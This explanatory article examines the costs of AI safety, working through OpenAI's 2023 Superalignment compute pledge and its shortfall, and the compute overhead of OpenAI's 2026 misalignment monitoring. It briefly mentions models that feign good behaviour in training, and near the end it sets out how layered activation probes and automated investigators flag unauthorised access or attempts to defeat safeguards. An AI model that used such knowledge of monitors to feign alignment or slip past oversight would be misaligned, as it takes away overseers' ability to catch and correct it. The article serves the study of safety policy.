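# How much AI developers have been willing to pay for safety

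## What a safety cost is and how conduct shows the limit a developer accepts

An alignment tax, or safety tax, is the extra cost of building or running an AI system safely, compared with the cheapest equally useful system built without that care. "Alignment" here means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. The cost can be processing capacity (compute), researchers' time, weaker performance, a later release or lost revenue. The companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier developers, mostly decide for themselves how much of this cost to accept. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

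Some safety techniques add perhaps a tenth to the cost of developing a model, while some alternative designs would multiply the cost of training by ten or by a thousand. Whether a developer adopts one depends on its willingness to pay, meaning the largest safety cost it would accept before choosing a less safe option. Public commitments, such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of its compute, are weak evidence of that limit. Developers' conduct when safety had a cost is better evidence, though it needs careful interpretation.

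### Three kinds of cost

In the winter of 2022–23, Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, sorted these costs into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a raw trained model into one aligned enough to release.

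OpenAI encountered a performance tax with InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model that it trained further to follow instructions. The first InstructGPT scored worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation. Mixing some of the original training data into the later training recovered most of the loss. Leike proposes measuring such losses by how much extra compute the aligned model needs at inference (when it is producing outputs) to match the old performance. If it needs T percent more, the tax is T percent. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100 percent. Leike also considers a model that must write four answers on a tenth of its tasks, and puts that tax at 40 percent. By his own definition it is 30 percent, since the model would have written the first of the four answers anyway. The error is harmless here,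 but it is easy to make with any safety cost, because the cost includes only what the developer spends beyond what it would have spent anyway.

InstructGPT also illustrates the development tax. OpenAI had to write software for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and training rewards the kind they prefer. It also had to hire and manage those people, and pay for compute and researchers. Leike's "pretty rough" guess is that all this cost between 5 and 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3. Most of the expense does not depend on the model's size, so in principle the percentage falls as models grow. Leike thinks it rises in practice, because an expensive model justifies a larger alignment team.

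For GPT-3, OpenAI took about nine months to collect prompts and demonstrations, collect comparisons, train the model and evaluate it. By the time of Leike's post, the company could do all this in about three months by reusing data and code. Leike warns against assuming that the time will keep falling, because the existing methods will stop being adequate once models do work that people struggle to judge. Developers will then have to build new methods before the time can start falling again.

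Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, separates performance, cost and date, and argues that which one matters depends on the kind of race. If the first system past some threshold improves so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage, a project that is 100 days late loses, even if its system is twice as capable and half the price. In a gradual contest over decades, 100 days hardly matter, and the designs that best combine performance with low cost win. A developer's limit on one kind of safety cost therefore does not necessarily apply to another. It might consistently accept using 30 percent more compute but refuse a one-month delay, or do the opposite.

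Leike was pessimistic about performance taxes in particular. He thought even a 10 percent tax might be prohibitive in the market, because customers who use a model through a programming interface can easily switch suppliers. Even a monopolist would lose something from a weaker product, and would forgo revenue for each day it held the product back.

A developer may accept a much higher tax when the AI system is not for sale. Leike considers using AI to do alignment research. If the research would cost 1 percent of a new model's development budget before any tax, a tax of 1,000 percent would bring it to 11 percent, which a developer might well tolerate. To judge a tax rate, one therefore needs to know the cost it applies to.

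### Paying the tax or reducing it

The standard way to divide the problem comes from Paul Christiano, a researcher who worked on alignment at OpenAI in the late 2010s. In his January 2017 slides, *Scalable AI control* (Christiano 2017), he starts from whatever AI technique works and looks for an "aligned analog", a version that is aligned and nearly as efficient, and that stays so as the underlying technology improves. If researchers can supply one, almost everyone is content to use it. Otherwise, developers have an incentive to "skimp" on alignment, and unaligned systems gain influence. That leaves a legal and political problem, whose difficulty depends on how close the researchers came to an aligned analog.

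That leaves two responses to an alignment tax. People can try to get developers to pay it, by persuading them individually or by helping them coordinate so that none loses by paying. Or they can try to reduce it, by advancing algorithms that are easier to align or by making existing ones easier to align. Christiano included both responses in the map of the field he presented in his talk *AI alignment landscape* (2019). Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented beneath the talk that much of what Christiano had filed under strategy and policy amounts to improving the ability to pay technical taxes.

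Most technical researchers work on reducing safety costs. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) explains that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when it is simple to implement and reduces general capability only slightly. Its method adds synthetic data to a developer's existing training mix, requires no new algorithm or architecture, and has only a marginal effect on capabilities.

Willingness to pay matters because some safety problems may not have a cheap solution of this sort. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven alignment techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail, such as sudden jumps in capability or models that learn early in training to feign good behaviour. It finds that the cheap techniques, including RLHF, share almost all their weaknesses. They all build on the same training process and assume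 that judging an answer is easier than producing it. Combining several of them therefore adds less protection than it seems to.

Two expensive proposals, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, avoided most of those weaknesses. Scientist AI is meant to explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals in it. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into pieces for weaker AI systems, and the combined result trains the next system. Dung and Mai reached these verdicts by reasoning about the techniques, without experiments, and call their analysis exploratory. If they are roughly right, the cheap options leave the same gap, and filling it costs more than private companies are likely to pay "due to the risk of falling behind". Dung and Mai think publicly financed projects may be better placed to fill it.

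They also count unwillingness to pay for safety as a failure mode, on a par with the technical ones. Their example is a proposal to build only AI at the 2010 level. Such systems could not cause a catastrophe, so the proposal has no technical flaw. It fails because better systems are so beneficial that many developers would keep building them.

A safer design provides its full protection as long as its safety cost stays within the limit the developer accepts. If the cost exceeds that limit, the developer builds something else, and the safer design protects no one, however good it is.

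An AI restricted to concepts that people can read is a convenient example. Today's language models compute with billions of numerical weights, and no one can follow in detail how they produce an answer. A developer that could read a model's internal steps would be much better able to notice deception or a dangerous plan. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), from a team at OpenAI, describes small models trained so that almost all their weights are zero and each internal unit connects to only a few others. In the sparsest, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The part of the model responsible for a simple task was roughly 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model of similar ability, and small enough to draw on a page. One such part, or circuit, decides whether a piece of Python text should close with a single or a double quotation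 mark, and has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

Weight-sparse models took 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of comparable capability. Gao and colleagues judged that such models are unlikely to reach the frontier, and suggested using them to study ordinary models or to cover narrow but important behaviours such as deception. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still described weight-sparse training as needing substantially more compute than ordinary training.

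Other teams have since tried to reduce the cost. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, leave the weights alone and force the signals passing through each layer into a small number of active features from a very large fixed set. To save memory, the chip calculates each feature's direction when needed instead of looking it up. At 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), they estimate that their design costs 8 to 14 times as much to train as an ordinary model of similar capability, which they call an "interpretability tax". Much of this tax comes from slower learning. Their model used 20 billion tokens of text to reach about the level that an ordinary one reached with 3 billion.

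Guide Labs, a company that builds readable models, reports a much smaller penalty. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, labelled more than a trillion tokens with about 33,000 human-readable concepts and trained an eight-billion-parameter model to route its predictions through them. They found a small, fixed penalty that did not grow over a thousandfold range of compute. The finished model came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark scores of similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times more compute. The readable concepts sit between a largely conventional network and its output, and part of each prediction still bypasses them, so this result is not directly comparable with the other two. Gao and colleagues were trying to make the computation itself readable, a stronger property that has so far carried a much larger penalty.

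Suppose a developer would accept at most a doubling of its training cost. Cutting the cost of a readable model from 1,000 times the usual amount to 10 times would be good research, but it wouldn't change what that developer deploys. A cut from 3 times to 1.9 would, because it brings the cost under the developer's limit. Anyone choosing between making a design cheaper and making developers more willing to pay therefore needs some idea of where the limit is.

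### Inferring the limit from choices

Asking AI developers how much they would give up for safety is the least reliable way to find out. A company gains from appearing careful, and its leaders may not know what they would do under pressure. Economists faced a similar difficulty with consumers. From 1938 onwards, Paul Samuelson developed an approach, later known as revealed preference, that infers what people value from what they choose, given what the alternatives cost. A shopper who pays more for one loaf when a cheaper one is on the shelf gives better evidence of preferring it than a questionnaire answer would.

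Applied to a safety measure, the inference needs three quantities in the same unit, whether dollars, months or percentages of compute:

- c is the cost of the measure to the developer.
- V is the value that the developer puts on the safety itself, apart from any advantage to the company.
- P is the private gain, meaning whatever else the measure brings the developer: fewer embarrassing incidents, a better reputation, easier recruitment, compliance with the law.

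A developer that acts on these values accepts the measure if V + P is at least c and refuses it otherwise, so V + P is the highest cost it would accept for that measure. A cost the developer has accepted is therefore a lower bound on V + P, and a cost it has refused is an upper bound.

Suppose a developer accepts a measure that costs 20 and brings a private gain of 15. V + P is then at least 20, so V is at least 5. An observer who overlooked the private gain would have put the minimum for V at 20, four times too high. If the developer later refuses a measure that would have brought the same safety and the same private gain at a cost of 40, V + P is below 40, so V is below 25. Together, the two choices show that V is at least 5 but less than 25.

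If a developer's private gain is at least as large as the cost, we can't infer anything about V from its acceptance of that cost, because a company with no interest in safety would have made the same choice. RLHF is the clearest case. Dung and Mai note that the method makes models more helpful and suppresses behaviour, such as insults, that companies want to avoid for ordinary commercial reasons. According to Leike, people preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was given worked examples. OpenAI spent perhaps 5 to 20 percent of GPT-3's development cost on this alignment technique, but it got a much better product in return, so V could have been zero.

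Although the sum of V and P determines the choice, it helps to separate them because P, the private gain, usually has a ceiling. Avoiding scandals is worth only as much as the scandals would have cost, and once a model is polite and reliable enough to sell, further caution adds little to revenue. A measure that costs far more than any plausible private gain will go ahead only if V covers the rest. A long record of cheap, profitable safety work is therefore poor evidence that a developer would take an expensive, unprofitable measure.

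The rule treats a company as a single chooser with steady preferences. But boards, founders, investors and safety staff disagree, and their relative influence changes, so a bound from one year may not hold in the next. V also depends on how much the measure improves safety. A developer may refuse a cheap safeguard because it thinks the safeguard would not work, so its refusal is little evidence of what it would pay for one it expected to work. Developers also decide based on the costs they expect. If a precaution costs twice the estimate, the developer accepted only the estimated cost, unless it kept paying after it learned the true figure.

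### Four checks on the evidence

The values of c and P are seldom known in real cases. Four questions cover most of the ways an apparent sacrifice can overstate, or occasionally understate, what a developer was willing to give up.

A safety cost shows what a developer is willing to accept only if the developer took it on voluntarily. If a law requires a safeguard and sets a penalty of 30 for leaving it out, a developer that spends 20 on compliance has picked the cheaper option. Avoiding the penalty counts as a private gain, and here it exceeds the cost of complying. The law can also have a less direct effect. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which examines the cost of making AI systems comply with the law, observes that assurance of compliance could lower the risk of liability for developers and their customers. In that case the measure would be an "alignment subsidy" rather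 than a tax. Refusals must also be voluntary to reveal a company's values, so failing to adopt a measure is not evidence of those values if the company lacked the money or the chips to do it.

Promising to bear a safety cost later is easier than bearing it now. If a developer pledges to bear a cost of 20 under certain conditions, thinks there is a one in four chance that those conditions will arise, and would honour the pledge if they did, it has so far accepted an expected cost of 5. If it also believes it could quietly drop the pledge, it has accepted less than that. The private gain comes early, because recruits, regulators and journalists hear of the pledge on the day it is announced. The promise becomes strong evidence when the conditions arise and the developer has to pay. Paying sets a lower bound on the cost it will accept, and failing to pay sets an upper bound. That failure is more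 telling than a refusal from a company that never promised anything, because breaking a public commitment has a cost of its own.

The safety cost, c in the rule, is the difference between what the developer did and what it would have done without the safety concern. If a company holds back a model for three months and cites safety, but its engineers needed two of those months to fix ordinary faults, the safety cost is one month. Outsiders usually can't see what the developer would have done otherwise, and sometimes no one knows. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with conservative restrictions that blocked some legitimate uses. Two rivals, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, launched with fewer restrictions and found more users. Leike offers this as an example of a performance tax but notes that the products differed in several other ways. The restrictions may explain all of the difference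 in users or almost none of it, and the bound on OpenAI's willingness to pay depends on how much they explain.

It is rarely possible to put a single number on the private gain, so a range has to do. For the measure that costs 20, the best available estimate might be that P lies between 10 and 25. Accepting the measure then implies a V of at least 10 if P is at the low end, but implies nothing about V if P is at the high end. The choice is therefore compatible with a developer that puts no value on safety for its own sake, and also with one that values it a good deal. The evidence is better when the private gain is plainly small, as when a company bears a cost that it does not publicise, or when the cost is so large that no plausible gain could cover it.

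Mistakes on these points tend to raise the apparent V, because developers have a motive to describe an expense as a sacrifice, to date it from the announcement, and to leave out the commercial reasons for it. Some errors lower it, since a company may give up projects or customers that outsiders never hear about. But losses that stay secret cannot correct the public record, and a reader who takes company statements at face value will usually set the lower bound too high.

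### Why the limit may never show

Even a perfect record of a developer's conduct may not reveal its limit. If a developer has adopted all ten safeguards it has faced, and the most demanding took 10 percent of its compute, its limit for measures of that kind is at least 10 percent. The limit could be 11 percent or 300 percent, and the record gives no evidence for one figure over the other. Only a refusal would put an upper bound on it, and refusals become likely only when someone proposes a measure above the limit.

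Such offers are scarce, partly because researchers who want their work adopted aim for low taxes, as *Alignment Pretraining* recommends. The techniques that reach developers have therefore already been selected for low taxes. Most designs with high taxes do not exist in usable form. Dung and Mai know of no state-of-the-art system trained by iterated amplification, and Scientist AI would need new training methods before anyone could compare it with a commercial model. A developer that does not use an unbuilt design has not refused it, so its conduct gives no upper bound on the tax it would accept.

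At the other extreme, some safety costs are too high to reveal much about the limit a developer accepts. No developer has trained a frontier model with the weight-sparse method, and none could at 100 times the usual compute, because a company already using most of its chips cannot devote a hundred times as much compute to one model, whatever its values. Dung and Mai describe the failure mode as low "willingness or capability" to pay, and an observer who sees only the outcome cannot tell whether a developer was unwilling or unable. At best, the observer learns that the developer's limit is below 100 times the usual compute, which was already easy to guess.

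That leaves a wide range between the modest costs that developers have had occasion to accept and the enormous ones that they could not have borne. Most of the designs that might offer stronger safety fall within it. A developer could narrow the range from below by accepting a much larger cost than before, or from above by rejecting a working safeguard whose cost it could bear. Even then, the result may hold only for costs of the same kind. For example, a company that pays for one-off safety measures from a fixed budget has not shown how much capability it would give up for safety year after year.

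## OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of its compute

In July 2023, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* that it would set aside "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for aligning superintelligence, by which it meant AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a new team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist. The team's goal was to solve the core technical problems within four years.

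OpenAI did not expect RLHF to work on superintelligent systems, because people would not be able to judge their outputs reliably. The company said that it had no other way to control such systems and that they could arrive within the decade.

The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human researcher, and then let many copies of it do most of the remaining work. To train it, the team would give people AI assistants to help them judge work too hard to judge alone, and would study how well training on easy tasks carries over to hard ones. To check the result, the team would run automated searches for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them. Leike told the podcaster Daniel Filan, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), that the strategy amounted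 to turning compute into alignment, and that this was why OpenAI had made the pledge.

Filan asked why the figure was 20 percent and not 5 or 80. Leike, whose team stood to benefit, answered that it had to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious. He thought it was the largest single investment in alignment to date, and plausibly larger than all the others combined. If the figure had been much larger, he said, people could have questioned whether OpenAI would deliver it while still training frontier models. No law or regulator required the pledge. "Nobody forced them to," Leike told Rob Wiblin on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in an interview about two weeks after the announcement.

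### A fixed quantity in a fast-growing company

Much of the public understood the pledge as a fifth of all the compute OpenAI would use. The South China Morning Post's report of the announcement, for instance, left out the words "to date", which were the clearest sign that the quantity was fixed. Leike explained in both interviews that "secured" covered the chips OpenAI could already use plus those it had on order. Compute it bought later did not count. When Filan asked whether OpenAI would keep to the same proportion as new compute arrived, Leike said it depended on how things went.

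The wording also didn't specify how quickly OpenAI would spend the compute. Jeremy Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work as saying that OpenAI never set clear rules for calculating the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent each year, or 1 to 2 percent a year for three years and most of it in the fourth.

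How much these readings differ depends on how fast OpenAI's compute grows. Suppose that its compute in the year from July 2023 is 1 unit, that this is also the "secured" base, and that the total triples every year. Over four years OpenAI then has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 units. Using 20 percent of the base each year takes 0.8 units, or 2 percent of the four-year total. Using 5 percent each year takes 0.2 units, or 0.5 percent. The back-loaded schedule also takes 0.2 units if the whole commitment is a fifth of one year's compute, but most of it would be used in the fourth year, when OpenAI has 27 times its initial compute.

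| Year from July | Total compute (units) | 20% of base each year | 5% of base each year | 1% for three years, then 17% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 0.20 (20% of that year's total) | 0.05 (5%) | 0.01 (1%) |
| 2024 | 3 | 0.20 (6.7%) | 0.05 (1.7%) | 0.01 (0.3%) |
| 2025 | 9 | 0.20 (2.2%) | 0.05 (0.6%) | 0.01 (0.1%) |
| 2026 | 27 | 0.20 (0.7%) | 0.05 (0.2%) | 0.17 (0.6%) |
| Four years | 40 | 0.80 (2%) | 0.20 (0.5%) | 0.20 (0.5%) |

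Many people understood the pledge to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, which would have been 8 units. That is ten times as much as 20 percent of the base each year, and forty times as much as either of the smaller schedules.

Tripling is close to OpenAI's own account of its growth. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that the company had 0.2 gigawatts of compute in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Those figures measure electrical power, and newer chips do more computing per watt. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If it quadruples every year, the four-year total is 85 units. Setting aside 20 percent of the base each year then uses 0.9 percent of the total, and setting aside 5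 percent uses 0.2 percent.

The purchase orders, however, make the pledge larger, because they raise the base above what OpenAI was running in July 2023. Suppose the chips on order tripled its capacity after a year. Providing 20 percent of the secured compute each year would then take 0.2 units in the first year and 0.6 in each of the other three, for a total of 2 units, or 5 percent of the original 40. Outsiders can't calculate the base exactly without knowing the size of the orders. But on any plausible figure, the pledge went from a large share of OpenAI's compute at the start to a small one by the end.

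Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2023 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of computing power. A fifth of that is roughly 20,600, or about a thousand for each of the 20 or so people then on the team. Epoch's estimate for the end of 2025 is 1.74 million, of which 20,600 is 1.2 percent, so the longer OpenAI delayed, the smaller the share of its computing it needed to meet the pledge. On the schedules that require less computing, the entire commitment is equivalent to running 20,600 H100s for a year, which the 2025 fleet could match in a little over four days.

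There was a reasonable case for waiting to use most of the compute. Leike told Wiblin that no existing method was ready to run at scale, and he told Filan that the automated researcher should be mostly finished in about three years. A team on that timetable would need most of its compute towards the end, when it had something worth running in thousands of copies. A small share in the first year is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, and OpenAI's response when the team asked for more is better evidence.

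### How OpenAI handled the team's requests

OpenAI set a compute budget for each team and reassessed it every quarter. Between reviews, researchers with a new project could ask for extra capacity, known inside the company as "flex" compute. About half a dozen people familiar with Superalignment's work told Kahn that its regular budget was far below the promised level and that senior managers routinely rejected its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals. Others, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

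All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. This small base was fixed, so the company's later growth cannot explain the shortfall.

The rejected requests also weaken the argument from timing, since a team with no use for more chips would not have kept asking for them. In December 2023 Superalignment published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising a superintelligence. One source told Kahn that the lack of compute had blocked more ambitious ideas. Leike had been more optimistic in the summer, when he told Wiblin he was fairly confident that the team could make a strong case for much more compute than the pledge provided if it had a good plan for spending it.

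In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and gave Altman the news. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board. He remained an employee until May 2024, but according to Kahn's sources he never came back to work and had no further part in directing the team. They said he had been the only team member with enough standing in the company to win arguments over compute.

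Five of the sources said that the team's difficulties grew worse after the crisis. Another disputed this and said the problems had been there from the beginning. If the shortage began in November, OpenAI probably became less willing to provide the compute because Sutskever, the main advocate for doing so, had lost his influence. If it began in July, the company's leaders were never prepared to release what they had announced. The two accounts overlap more than they conflict. Everyone agreed that the team never came near 20 percent, and Sutskever was still chief scientist and on the board for the team's first four months. The crisis may have made the shortage worse, but it can't have caused all of it.

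### Leike's resignation and the end of the team

Leike resigned in May 2024, within days of Sutskever's departure. He wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for several months, and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024) that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time. He also wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

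OpenAI then disbanded Superalignment and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Several safety researchers from other teams left in the same months. The team had existed for just over ten of the pledge's 48 months.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike publicly and described a different approach to safety. In Kahn's summary, OpenAI would emphasise testing models already in development much more than theoretical work to make future, more powerful models safe. Altman and Brockman did not say what would happen to the pledged compute.

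### The New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 percent

Nearly two years later, in April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in a *New Yorker* profile of Altman that the team had actually received between 1 and 2 percent "of the company's compute", according to four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. A researcher on the team said that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this passage of the profile at length in *OpenAI #16* (2026).

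Taken literally, "the company's compute" means everything OpenAI was running while the team existed. That differs from the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and is larger if chips on order don't count as secured. The figure also covers only the Superalignment team, so it excludes any compute that other teams used on the same problem.

In the first year in the table, when OpenAI has 1 unit of compute, the team's 1 to 2 percent is 0.01 to 0.02 units. Under a schedule of 20 percent each year, the team was due 0.2 units, so it got between a twentieth and a tenth of that. Under a schedule of 5 percent each year, it got between a fifth and two fifths of what it was due, and under the back-loaded schedule it got the full amount. The amounts are somewhat larger if measured against the July 2023 base, because OpenAI was growing during those months. If the company's compute averaged twice that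 base, the team received 2 to 4 percent of the base, which is far below 20 percent but not so far below 5.

The top of the *New Yorker*'s range happens to match the 2 percent at the foot of the table, but this doesn't show that the team got the compute it was due. Providing 20 percent of the base each year comes to only 2 percent of four years' compute because the last year, when OpenAI is far larger, dominates the total. In the first year, the same schedule required 20 percent of OpenAI's compute.

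The real share could be even smaller if the four people were counting machines or electrical power, because older chips do less computing per machine and per watt. However, nearly all of this evidence comes from anonymous current or former insiders, and some of the *New Yorker*'s four may also have spoken to Kahn, so the reports may be less independent than they look. They do agree with each other and with what Leike said under his own name. Many of Kahn's sources also had a reason to stay quiet, because under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, departing staff could lose their shares if they criticised the company.

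Farrow and Marantz also report that Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI had pledged a fraction of chips that it already had or had ordered, so it could have given the team the compute by taking it from other research or from products. If Murati meant that OpenAI would never have accepted that loss, she was describing the limit of what it was willing to give up for safety.

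### What OpenAI told the senators

On 22 July 2024, five US senators wrote to Altman about safety at OpenAI. In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2024), they first asked whether the company planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research. If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was dedicating. Like much of the press, the senators left out the words "secured to date", and so asked about a bigger promise than OpenAI had made.

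OpenAI replied that it had committed at least 20 percent of the compute it had secured to AI safety over a multi-year period. It said it had always intended this for safety efforts across the company, not for one team, and that it continued to uphold the commitment. It gave no figure for spending so far. On 1 August Altman wrote on X that, "as we said last july", the commitment was to "safety efforts across the entire company". Engadget reproduced his post in *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access to its next AI model*.

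OpenAI was right that the compute did not belong to a single team. In its 2023 announcement, the company promised the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet", and said it expected many teams to contribute. Well before any dispute, Leike told Wiblin that the compute was for the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team", and that another team might spend much of it on scaling up Superalignment's methods.

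In its announcement, OpenAI pledged the compute to one problem, controlling systems much smarter than people, rather than to AI safety in general. It said the new team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make models like ChatGPT safer and to reduce misuse, bias and other harms. When Wiblin asked what would happen to that existing work, Leike said that monitoring for abuse and preventing users from getting around a model's safeguards had to continue, but as part of the ChatGPT product. He said Superalignment was for problems that did not exist yet.

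The broader definition makes the pledge much easier to meet. Leike had told Filan that probably more than a hundred people were working on aligning OpenAI's current models. That work made ChatGPT a better product, and OpenAI would have paid for it anyway. If the compute used for it counts towards the 20 percent, the company might meet the pledge without spending anything extra on safety.

The new wording also replaced "four years" with "a multi-year period", which has no end date. Altman's version, like the senators' question, referred to 20 percent of "the computing resources" without limiting this to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Taken literally, his statement meant that OpenAI had committed far more compute, for a much less specific purpose.

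### No public accounting since

OpenAI does not appear to have published a breakdown of how much of the pledged compute it has used, either for superintelligence alignment or for safety in general. It also does not appear to have since pledged a specific share of its compute to safety research. The closest it came to a new pledge was in August 2026, when it paused some of its frontier training and moved resources towards safety, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). The 20 percent in Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026) is the extra compute that OpenAI's monitoring uses, and is unrelated to the pledge.

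The original four years end in July 2027. If the pledge lets OpenAI leave most of the compute until late in that period, then as of December 2026 it still has about seven months to meet it, and a few days' use of its present fleet might be enough. Outsiders could not confirm that OpenAI had met the pledge without knowing the total that the 20 percent applied to, what counted as superintelligence alignment and how much compute went to it.

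### What the refusals imply about the limit

OpenAI got much of its own benefit from the pledge before it had to pay anything. Altman had earlier talked of endowing a prize for alignment research, according to the *New Yorker*, but by the spring of 2023 he was arguing for a team inside the company. Leike told the magazine that the arrangement was "a pretty effective retention tool". The pledge also impressed outsiders. The compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars, and at least one prominent commentator argued that no company would spend that much just for show. This argument was weak because OpenAI had only promised the money, with no payment schedule and no outside check.

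The compute OpenAI delivered is better evidence of what it would accept than the announcement is. It gave the team 1 to 2 percent of its compute, so the combined value it put on the work, V + P, was at least that high. It did not give the team 20 percent of the July 2023 base in the first year, so its limit for this programme at that time was probably lower. The rejected flex requests suggest that the limit was much closer to what the team received, since managers were turning down additions to an already small budget. How close depends on the size of the requests, which Kahn's sources did not give.

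This bound applies to only one research programme. OpenAI's leaders may have concluded that Superalignment's research was unlikely to work, and that the same chips would do more for safety if used to test current models. Altman and Brockman's statement after Leike left is consistent with that. A change of mind is less likely to explain the whole shortfall, because the team was short of the promised compute from the start, when OpenAI was still describing the team's work as critical to the company's mission.

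The vague wording also made breaking the promise less damaging to OpenAI's reputation. OpenAI never had to announce it was abandoning the pledge, and told the senators it was upholding it. The refusals may have done the company little harm, in which case they are not much more informative than if it had never promised anything.

Keeping the pledge in full would not have shown much about whether OpenAI would give up compute for safety permanently, either. On the schedule of 20 percent of the base each year, it would have given up a fifth of its compute in the first year and less than 1 percent in the fourth. A safer design that used 20 percent more compute for every model would keep taking the same share however large the company grew, and OpenAI did not offer a lasting commitment of that kind in 2023.

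## The computing cost of safeguards that run all the time

In August 2026, three years after the pledge, OpenAI extended its automated monitoring to much more of the work its most capable models do. It estimated that the monitors added roughly 20 percent to the computing used for the work they covered. A developer can reuse research results in later models at little extra cost, but monitors have to examine every new piece of work, so the cost of monitoring grows roughly in proportion to the amount of work.

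In the earlier example, in which OpenAI's compute tripled every year, the pledge of 20 percent of the 2023 base each year came to 0.8 units over four years. A safeguard that takes 2 percent of all compute uses the same amount over that period. It takes 0.02 units in the first year and 0.54 in the fourth, and if growth continued it would take 1.62 in the fifth, after the pledge had expired.

A recurring cost is also better evidence of what a developer will accept, because the developer has to keep accepting it. OpenAI could narrow its monitoring in any month, and people outside the company might not notice.

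### How OpenAI's monitoring works

The simplest monitor is a second model that reads everything the first one writes. If the second is about as capable as the first, this could double the cost of inference, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly digest of research papers. Developers therefore run a cheap check on everything and a more expensive one only on whatever looks suspicious.

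An activation probe adds little computation because it reuses numbers the model has already computed. Each time a language model produces a token (a word or part of a word), it computes a large set of internal numbers called activations. A probe is a small formula trained to detect signs of trouble in them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a 27-billion-parameter model. A probe on all its layers needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate four-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

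OpenAI described its own system in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Probes run on every token and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which use more compute as a case escalates. The investigators check the model's actions, its written reasoning where available and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. By October, when the company published *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the internal system had four automated layers: probes, a model that reviews what they flag, an agent that investigates, and a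 further investigation.

The overhead of a system like this is the compute for the first check plus the compute for reviewing whatever work that check passes on. If the probes use almost no compute, an overhead of 20 percent could mean that OpenAI reviews a fifth of the activity using as much compute as it took to produce, or a twentieth of it using four times as much. The estimate covers only compute, so it leaves out engineers' time and chips that stand idle while staff investigate an alarm.

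### Twenty percent of what?

When OpenAI announced the figure, it required the monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools, for example to run code, during reinforcement learning (RL) or evaluations. In RL, a model makes many attempts at a task and training rewards the successful ones. For Astra, Sol's more capable successor, OpenAI also required the monitoring for all other tool use. The monitoring had previously concentrated on coding agents inside the company, long-running sessions and OpenAI's largest RL runs, and had not covered all tool use.

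The requirement did not cover work without tools, weaker models, or pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The overhead for the whole company is therefore 0.20 times the share of total compute that goes to monitored inference. The monitors add 6 percent to OpenAI's total compute if that share is 30 percent, and 2 percent if it is 10 percent.

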